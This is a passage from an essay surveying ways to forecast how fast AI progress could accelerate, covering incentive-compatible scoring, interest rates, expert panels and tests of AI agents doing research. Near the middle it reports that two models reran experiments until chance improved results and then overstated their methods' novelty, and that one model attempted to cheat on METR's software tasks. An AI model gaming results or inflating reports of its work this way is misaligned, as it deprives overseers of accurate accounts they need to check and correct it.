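In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, a second competed to be closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and a third could win only by lottery. Compared with the lottery group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower in the first group, 0.52 lower in the second and 0.34 lower in the lottery group itself, where a few very bad forecasts had raised the average. When the researchers scored people's full ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first but still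 better than the lottery group.

So predicting a skilled panel's forecasts can motivate people almost as well as predicting real outcomes. However, the superforecasters on that panel were competing to predict real outcomes. On takeoff, both teams would be predicting each other's forecasts, with no outcome to check either team's against.

A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that the government never adopted. The teams' answers converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that their policy recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The hindsight check is useful evidence, but the convergence is not, because the forecasters were paid to converge. The 2022 existential-risk tournament also rewarded people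 for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, but its experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely at the end.

The main objection is that people may aim for an error they expect others to make. In the model of Karger and colleagues, a forecaster cares both about the truth, with weight α, and about the prize for matching others, with weight π. Their best report is:

(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

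Suppose an economist privately expects a takeoff of 24 months but thinks the other team will say 60. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should report 51. The organisers would then see two teams in close agreement and learn little about what she believes.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for questions like the ones on which they earned their records, but much less so for takeoff. Karger and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has evidence that the other team might lack. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the evidence. The calculation is different for unpublished results inside an AI company, because an outsider's chance of finding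 them may be close to zero.

Their best reply is that without reciprocal scoring, an organiser who can't observe the truth has no way to reward effort. The lottery group's worse forecasts support this. The method could therefore get skilled people to think hard about takeoff, though their agreement would not show that they were right.

### Bayesian truth serum and surprisingly popular answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The person's score has two parts. One rewards good predictions of those shares, and the other depends on the answer the person gave:

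ln(x / y)

Here x is the share of people who gave that answer, and y is the geometric mean of the shares that everyone predicted for it. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group expected.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who enjoyed a film will usually give a higher estimate of how many others enjoyed it than someone who hated it. Each person should therefore expect their own true opinion to be the one whose popularity the rest of the group is most likely to underestimate. In a large group, if the others answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and differs only in the evidence they have seen.

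In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues showed that the same two questions can also help a group choose an answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. More people therefore say no than the group predicted, so the rule picks "no" even if most people said yes. Across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, medical images and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

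Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether superintelligence will arrive within two years of AGI:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving this answer | 35% | 65% |
| Prediction by each person who says yes | 45% | 55% |
| Prediction by each person who says no | 20% | 80% |
| Average prediction | 29% | 71% |
| Truth-serum score for the answer | +0.28 | −0.08 |

The majority says no, but 35% is more than the predicted 29%, so the surprisingly popular answer is yes. (The truth serum's geometric means are 27% for yes and 70% for no, which give the scores in the last row.)

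This would be the right choice if the 35 had seen something important that the others had missed. But the table would look the same, and the rule would pick the same answer, if the 35 had all read the same unconvincing essays and the other 65 had not noticed how many people believed those essays. AI researchers also don't seem to know each other's views well, judging by AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The evidence for these methods also comes from problems unlike takeoff forecasting. Karger and colleagues cite work by Frank and others showing that the truth serum makes people more honest in online surveys, but dishonesty is probably a smaller problem for takeoff forecasts than ignorance. Other evidence comes from questions that some people could already answer, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, whereas perhaps nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be.

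Organisers could at least check whether the methods work on AI by mixing takeoff questions with ones that resolve within a year. If the surprisingly popular answers about chips and training costs were consistently more accurate than the majority's, that would be some reason to trust the surprisingly popular answers about takeoff. Organisers could also let panel members vote later on what has happened, as some expert panels do.

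### Long-term interest rates

Bond investors also make judgements about the distant future, and they can lose money on them long before 2200. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Borrowers then have to offer savers a higher rate. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

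r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, σ measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time, and ρ is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance of dying. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In an online essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues allowed for uncertainty. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing human extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. Their model gave these increases in the 30-year real rate, compared with a world in which nobody expected such AI:

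| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who saw the mistake could profit by betting against government bonds. Chow and colleagues estimated the total available at about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone, a large sum for professional investors to overlook.

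*US-Anleihen* (2026) gives a 30-year real rate of 3.19% on 23 November 2026, twice the level at the end of 2022. Four days earlier, an auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds produced the highest real yield since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). If expectations about AI were the only cause, the 1.6-point rise in the 30-year rate would correspond to a 20% to 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

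Expectations of very fast growth from AI are certainly not the only cause of higher bond yields. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) points to heavy government borrowing, expected central-bank rate rises and the sale of almost $220 billion of bonds by large technology companies so far that year, more than double the total for 2025. *Whither Real Rates?*, on the economics blog Econbrowser, cites government deficits and a loss of confidence in policy. *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* (Dolan, 2026) does attribute much of the rise to AI, because companies are investing huge sums in it and may become more productive. But a company can borrow to build a data centre, and an investor can lend to it, without either expecting growth of 30% a year.

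A better test is whether interest rates move when investors learn something about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. Investors seem to respond to AI progress, although the simple theory predicts that yields would rise rather than fall.

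In a standard model, the falls imply that a typical release made investors expect either slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations consistent with faster growth. AI might mainly enrich people who own shares, while the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose income. Good news about AI might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

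Economic models also disagree about how AGI would affect interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca had found that competition for wealth before transformative AI arrives could raise one-year rates to 10–16%. With predictions this far apart, an observer can't infer much about investors' beliefs from interest rates alone.

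Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They argue that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so a rich minority's wish to spend now would still push rates up, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people. This is reasonable for growth of that size, but less convincing for the 11% growth in Maresca's model.

They also defend the general ability of markets to reveal information. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after news of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals were flat. Lithium was the secret ingredient, but some people already knew that, and their knowledge could have reached the market through trades or gossip. Nobody has comparable inside knowledge of how fast a takeoff will be.

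Even if the simple theory is right, interest rates are better evidence of when AI will transform the economy than of how quickly it will get from AGI to superintelligence. Chow and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to fast and slow takeoffs, because it depends on how much people expect to consume before the bond matures. Ana, who expects 20% growth for fifteen years, and Ben, who expects output to double within a single year, would both want a far higher return on a 30-year bond than it pays today.

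Chow and colleagues suggest creating bonds whose payments rise with GDP. Comparing the prices of ten-year and thirty-year versions could show when investors expect growth to jump, and perhaps how sharply. The comparison would show much less about how likely they think a catastrophe is, because investors could not collect on a bond after human extinction.

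## The 2025 pilot study on a threefold acceleration of AI progress

Metaculus forecasts may not be scored until 2200, and bond prices move for many reasons besides AI. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied a narrower question with a much nearer date. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029, and how their answers would change if AI turned out to be good at AI research.

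### What threefold means

The target was for effective compute to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew by a factor g each year in the earlier period and h in the later one, the target requires:

h² = g⁶, so h = g³

Tripling the pace therefore requires much faster growth than tripling the yearly factor. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold. A year's worth of the old progress would then take four months.

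Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical computing power unlikely, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software. Suppose the old tenfold annual growth came from using four times as much computing power each year, on algorithms that became 2.5 times as efficient. If computing power keeps growing fourfold, algorithms would have to become 250 times as efficient every year to fit three years of the old growth into one. Since 2.5⁶ is about 244, software progress would have to be roughly six times as fast as before. Both groups expected the fastest gains in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and reason.

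Measuring effective compute also requires judging when the old algorithms, given more computing power and about three months of adaptation, perform as well as a newer model. No single benchmark is enough for this, because a test on which the older model can score above zero may be too easy for the newer one. Researchers have often compared how well models predict text, but this misses what post-training adds. The old algorithms might also never catch up, however much computing power they had. METR and the institute therefore left the comparison to a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

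That was probably the best available choice, but it makes the forecasts hard to score. Nobody has committed to convening the panel in 2029, and real panellists might disagree about how much better one model was than another.

### The forecasts

The median forecasts of a threefold acceleration before 2029 were:

| Condition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
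| AI beats humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Much lower for some |

RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to reach the required score of 1.4 by 2027. One participant described that score as roughly the average of the best human scores. Another participant thought that novelty and open-ended planning matter a lot for speeding up AI research, and that RE-Bench captures neither well.

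The groups disagreed much more about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The specialists' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, because both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions. Doubling a forecast of 0.4%, for example, gives only 0.8%, while doubling one of 20% gives 40%.

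Participants' written explanations suggest they were partly answering different questions. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and also doubted that AGI would cause such upheavals, because of physical barriers and human intervention. As in the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, people could nearly agree about what AI would be able to do and still disagree about the consequences.

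All these medians come from very few people. Even if METR had drawn the eight specialists at random from a larger group, the range from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would contain the larger group's median only about 93% of the time. That range could be very wide, since participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The specialists were also not a random sample. Five of the eight had an advanced degree or research experience in the field, and all had some experience of forecasting AI trends, so they cannot represent AI researchers in general.

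METR wanted to understand the disagreement better before running a larger and more representative survey, but no such survey seems to have followed. The closest substitute is one wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers designed that wave's questions around the idea that AI-driven improvements in AI development could cause an explosion of capabilities.

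### What the conditional forecasts imply

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Write A for the threefold acceleration and C for AI beating human researchers at month-long projects. A coherent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|C) × P(C) + P(A|not C) × (1 − P(C))

If a superforecaster gives an acceleration an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if C happens, then P(C) is at most 44%, because the overall 8% includes the cases where C happens, so 0.18 × P(C) cannot exceed 0.08. P(C) is 44% only if the forecaster thinks an acceleration is impossible without C. If they give an acceleration a 3% chance without C, then P(C) is (8 − 3) / (18 − 3), or one in three.

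This reasoning works for one person but not for a group's medians. In the following invented group, each forecaster is coherent and thinks an acceleration impossible without C:

| | P(C) | P(A given C) | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Dev | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Ella | 90% | 18% | 16.2% |
| Median | 90% | 18% | 8% |

The medians for A match those of the real superforecasters, but the median for C is 90%, more than twice the limit for a single person. The three medians come from different people or different combinations of people, so they need not be consistent with each other.

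The formula allows almost any value of P(C), up to 98%, for a specialist who moved from 20% to 20.5%. The specialist may have already expected AI to manage month-long projects, so success would barely change the forecast. With P(C) at 90%, failure would lower it to 15.5%. Or the specialist may have thought the main obstacle was something else, such as the computing power that experiments need. The deadline may also have mattered, because the last two-year period that counts runs from January 2027 to December 2028. If AI became good enough only at the end of 2027, and progress continued at the old pace until then, five years' worth of progress would have to happen in 2028 alone.

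The specialists put the probability of an acceleration above 50% if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers (the last condition in the first table). Many of them therefore apparently thought that AI could beat people at month-long projects and still be unable to do important parts of a researcher's job. But the median may also have stayed almost the same because some specialists raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

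If AI proves able to compete at month-long projects, the gap between the median forecasts of acceleration shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded from this that seeing whether AI can do so would resolve most of the disagreement. But if AI fails, the superforecaster in the example falls to 3% and the specialist to 15.5%, which leaves them about as far apart as before.

### Conditional trees

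The Forecasting Research Institute had already developed a method for finding questions whose answers would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. Experts propose nearer events that bear on a distant one, and forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how the distant outcome depends on it. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The distant event was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

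Researchers can then rank the nearer questions by how far the answers should move people's opinions. The simplest measure is the expected change in the forecast:

P(C) × |P(A|C) − P(A)| + (1 − P(C)) × |P(A|not C) − P(A)|

The superforecaster who gives C a one-in-three chance would raise the forecast by 10 points if C happened and lower it by 5 if it didn't, so the expected size of the change is 6.7 points. If the same person gave AI a 90% chance of beating humans on RE-Bench, success would raise the forecast from 8% to 8.3% and failure would lower it to 5.3%, so the expected size of the change would be about half a point. A question can therefore rank low either because people are already confident of the answer or because they don't think it matters.

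*Conditional Trees* makes the structure of the argument a subject of forecasting, which also helps people see where they differ. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests filling in one's own probabilities for another person's chain of questions. If the result is far from one's direct forecast, the two people probably disagree about which events matter as well as how likely they are.

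The rankings depend on participants correctly predicting how they would change their minds. A superforecaster who said 18% in 2025 might watch AI complete a month-long project and decide that the project was easier than it had looked, instead of updating as they had predicted. Surveying the same participants again after a condition is met would be a useful check.

### AI on open-ended research

By late 2026, AI had not met the month-long condition in the most comparable public tests, though it could do more of the work than some experts had expected.

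In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

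The agents did the engineering without help, including debugging their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. Their research judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests, and neither spent even half of its budget for model use. AI reviewers rejected most of their drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Nearly all of these failures occurred again when GPT-5.6 Sol was run on one of the questions.

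Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation or policy, to forecast the results. Their median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so even people who knew the field well misjudged which parts of the job AI could do.

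Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research rather than improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, AI could speed up progress a great deal before it could write a good paper.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test that did have a score to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Their results were compared with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the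 figure at 15% after allowing for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better results by chance, and then described their methods as more novel and useful than they were. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents were writing papers rather than trying to raise a single number. Inflated results are a problem for a company hoping to automate research because a person has to check everything.

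Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra scored highest, apparently by partly reconstructing the published method, but neither model fully solved the task. So the models still had difficulty implementing a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one.

Neither test exactly matches the condition in the pilot. The agents worked for days, while the human authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had worked for months. But more time probably would not have fixed those two papers, because the agents left much of their budget unspent. Better models might have, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer systems.

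Other evidence is harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's earlier attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks is an extreme example of this difficulty. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, so Sol could fall far below the month-long mark or well above it depending on the scoring rule alone. METR considered none of the estimates robust, and concluded that Sol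 did not make fully automated AI research possible.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that such benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research, which is messier than tasks a computer can grade automatically. The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest the same.

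### A faster pace without automated researchers

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Researchers were mainly using it as an assistant.

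Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details could give other companies a road map for going faster.

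If the estimate is roughly right, the month-long project is a weaker crux. The superforecaster's 44% limit rested on the assumption that progress could not triple unless AI beat human researchers at such projects. But if AI can double the pace of progress by assisting researchers, a better assistant might triple it. P(A|not C) would then be well above zero, and AI's failure to write a publishable paper would be less reassuring to someone worried about a fast takeoff.

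If effective compute grew at twice its 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would have to grow at four times that pace in 2028 to meet the threefold target by the deadline. However, METR measured Anthropic's progress with an index of benchmark scores, against a later baseline. If progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, doubling it would reach the threefold pace, which would still have to last for two years.

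The evidence about that baseline is mixed. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models began in 2024, but it may be confined to fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR, however, warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent doubling look more impressive than it is. METR's estimate also depends on the choice of companies, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

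Even a clear acceleration would take time to confirm. METR (2026) points out in a July research note that progress in capabilities is a lagging measure, because observers see it only after someone has built a model with the new abilities. If the threefold pace began in January 2027, forecasters could not tell until the end of 2028 whether it had lasted the required two years.

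## Repeated expert panels and economists' forecasts

METR's pilot study questioned 18 people once. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger and surveys its members about once a month. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

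In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' questionnaire. They mostly expected AI to spread steadily. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, which is surprising because company researchers and academics expected quite different futures in interviews by Field and colleagues.

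### A coding forecast overtaken within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the survey's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. One question was about the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, because better coding is one way AI could speed up AI research. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

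The miss is embarrassing, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. On a test this short, luck alone can easily move a score by 12 points. A quarter of the superforecasters had also forecast at least 60% by 2030, so some of them expected much faster progress than the median forecast.

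The panel's forecast for FrontierMath was also too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, but it had easily passed that by September 2026. These two misses do not show that the panel underestimates everything, because they are subject to the same early-scoring bias as Todd's scorecard.

The panel expected no abrupt change in physical inputs. Its median forecast was that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year.

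### Dates for AGI

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

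The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the group gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50%, or about 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because they treat the group's medians as if one person had given them all. Superforecasters also gave AGI this century an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

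Two other answers from the same wave give some evidence about takeoff speed, which a date for AGI alone does not show. Panellists forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, using the 80% success threshold. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling in about seven months. Yet the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians imply that each doubling would soon take two and a half to three years.

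The experts apparently expected a sharp slowdown, although the two medians may come from different people's answers. The superforecasters expected a milder one, forecasting eight hours in 2028. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

The institute also repeated a question from its first wave, about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with earlier technologies'. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

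The same people answered both times, so a change of sample cannot explain the rise, though it could in AI Impacts' surveys. But individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Some of them had presumably changed their minds, and others may never have had a firm view.

### The question about rapid progress

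LEAP's best-known figure on the speed of AI progress came from a badly worded question. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario, a capable collaborator in the moderate one, and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the first version of the white paper reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

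Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and another user, who writes as titotal, explained it in detail. A share of panellists is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will read the scenarios differently. The share she should expect is:

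0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%

A second expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance but expects only 1% of the panel to choose it wrongly. His answer is also 22%:

0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 1% = 22%

So two people can give the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so an expert does best by reporting the average. If it used absolute error, the first expert's best answer would be 15%.

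Most panellists probably didn't do this arithmetic at the end of a question more than three pages long. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and the institute's staff had described it in two different ways. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and better labelling cannot separate them.

The institute corrected the white paper and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the design, saying that researchers can score a forecast of what the panel will say, whereas people in 2030 may still argue about which scenario came true. He also said that the error does not greatly affect the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but the 23% figure is still not a probability. As titotal suggests, the institute could ask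 people what they believe and add a second question that it can score.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expects less has no lower option, and may take the slow scenario as the least that could happen. The correction does not address this problem, and AI Impacts' experiments with wording suggest that it could have changed the answers a good deal.

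In later waves, panellists also made forecasts conditional on the scenarios, which avoids the first problem. In the ninth, they forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert forecast was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds to the danger by leaving less time to adapt. But speed alone does not account for the fivefold difference, because the rapid scenario also has far more powerful AI for the rest of the century.

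### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used three similar scenarios to separate how capable AI will become from what capable AI will do to the economy, two questions that forecasters usually answer together. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. This time participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match in 2030.

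They also put in far more work than most survey respondents, spending eight hours on average and earning $100 an hour. The time required may be why so few of the 4,866 experts contacted took part: 147 finished, and 121 met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who answered were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference.

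On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the median forecasts for yearly growth in US output, after inflation:

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
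| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts together give a median forecast of about 4% annual growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. Growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the typical expert expects AI that surpasses people at most tasks to return growth to roughly its pace in the post-war boom. That is a big change by ordinary standards, because even at 3.5% a year output doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%, and the economy of 2050 is a quarter larger.

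Under rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80% range for annual economic growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, output would take about ten years to double, far longer than the four years in Christiano's definition of takeoff.

The economists' overall forecast may seem odd, since they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expected growth close to today's 2.4%. Their answers fit together, though. For 2025–29 the median forecasts were 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

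0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

If the economists became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. But if they kept the same probabilities and expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the weighted average would be 6.2%.

LEAP's experts expected somewhat more growth when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in June and July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, under rapid progress, the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The two questions cover different countries. LEAP also has a smaller share of economists, who tend to forecast lower growth than AI experts, so part of the gap probably comes from the panel's makeup.

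### The dispute over explosive growth

Some researchers expect far more growth. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2024 review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth (growth far above recent trends) by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil also thinks AGI is decades away, so someone can expect AGI to arrive late and still think its economic effects might be enormous.

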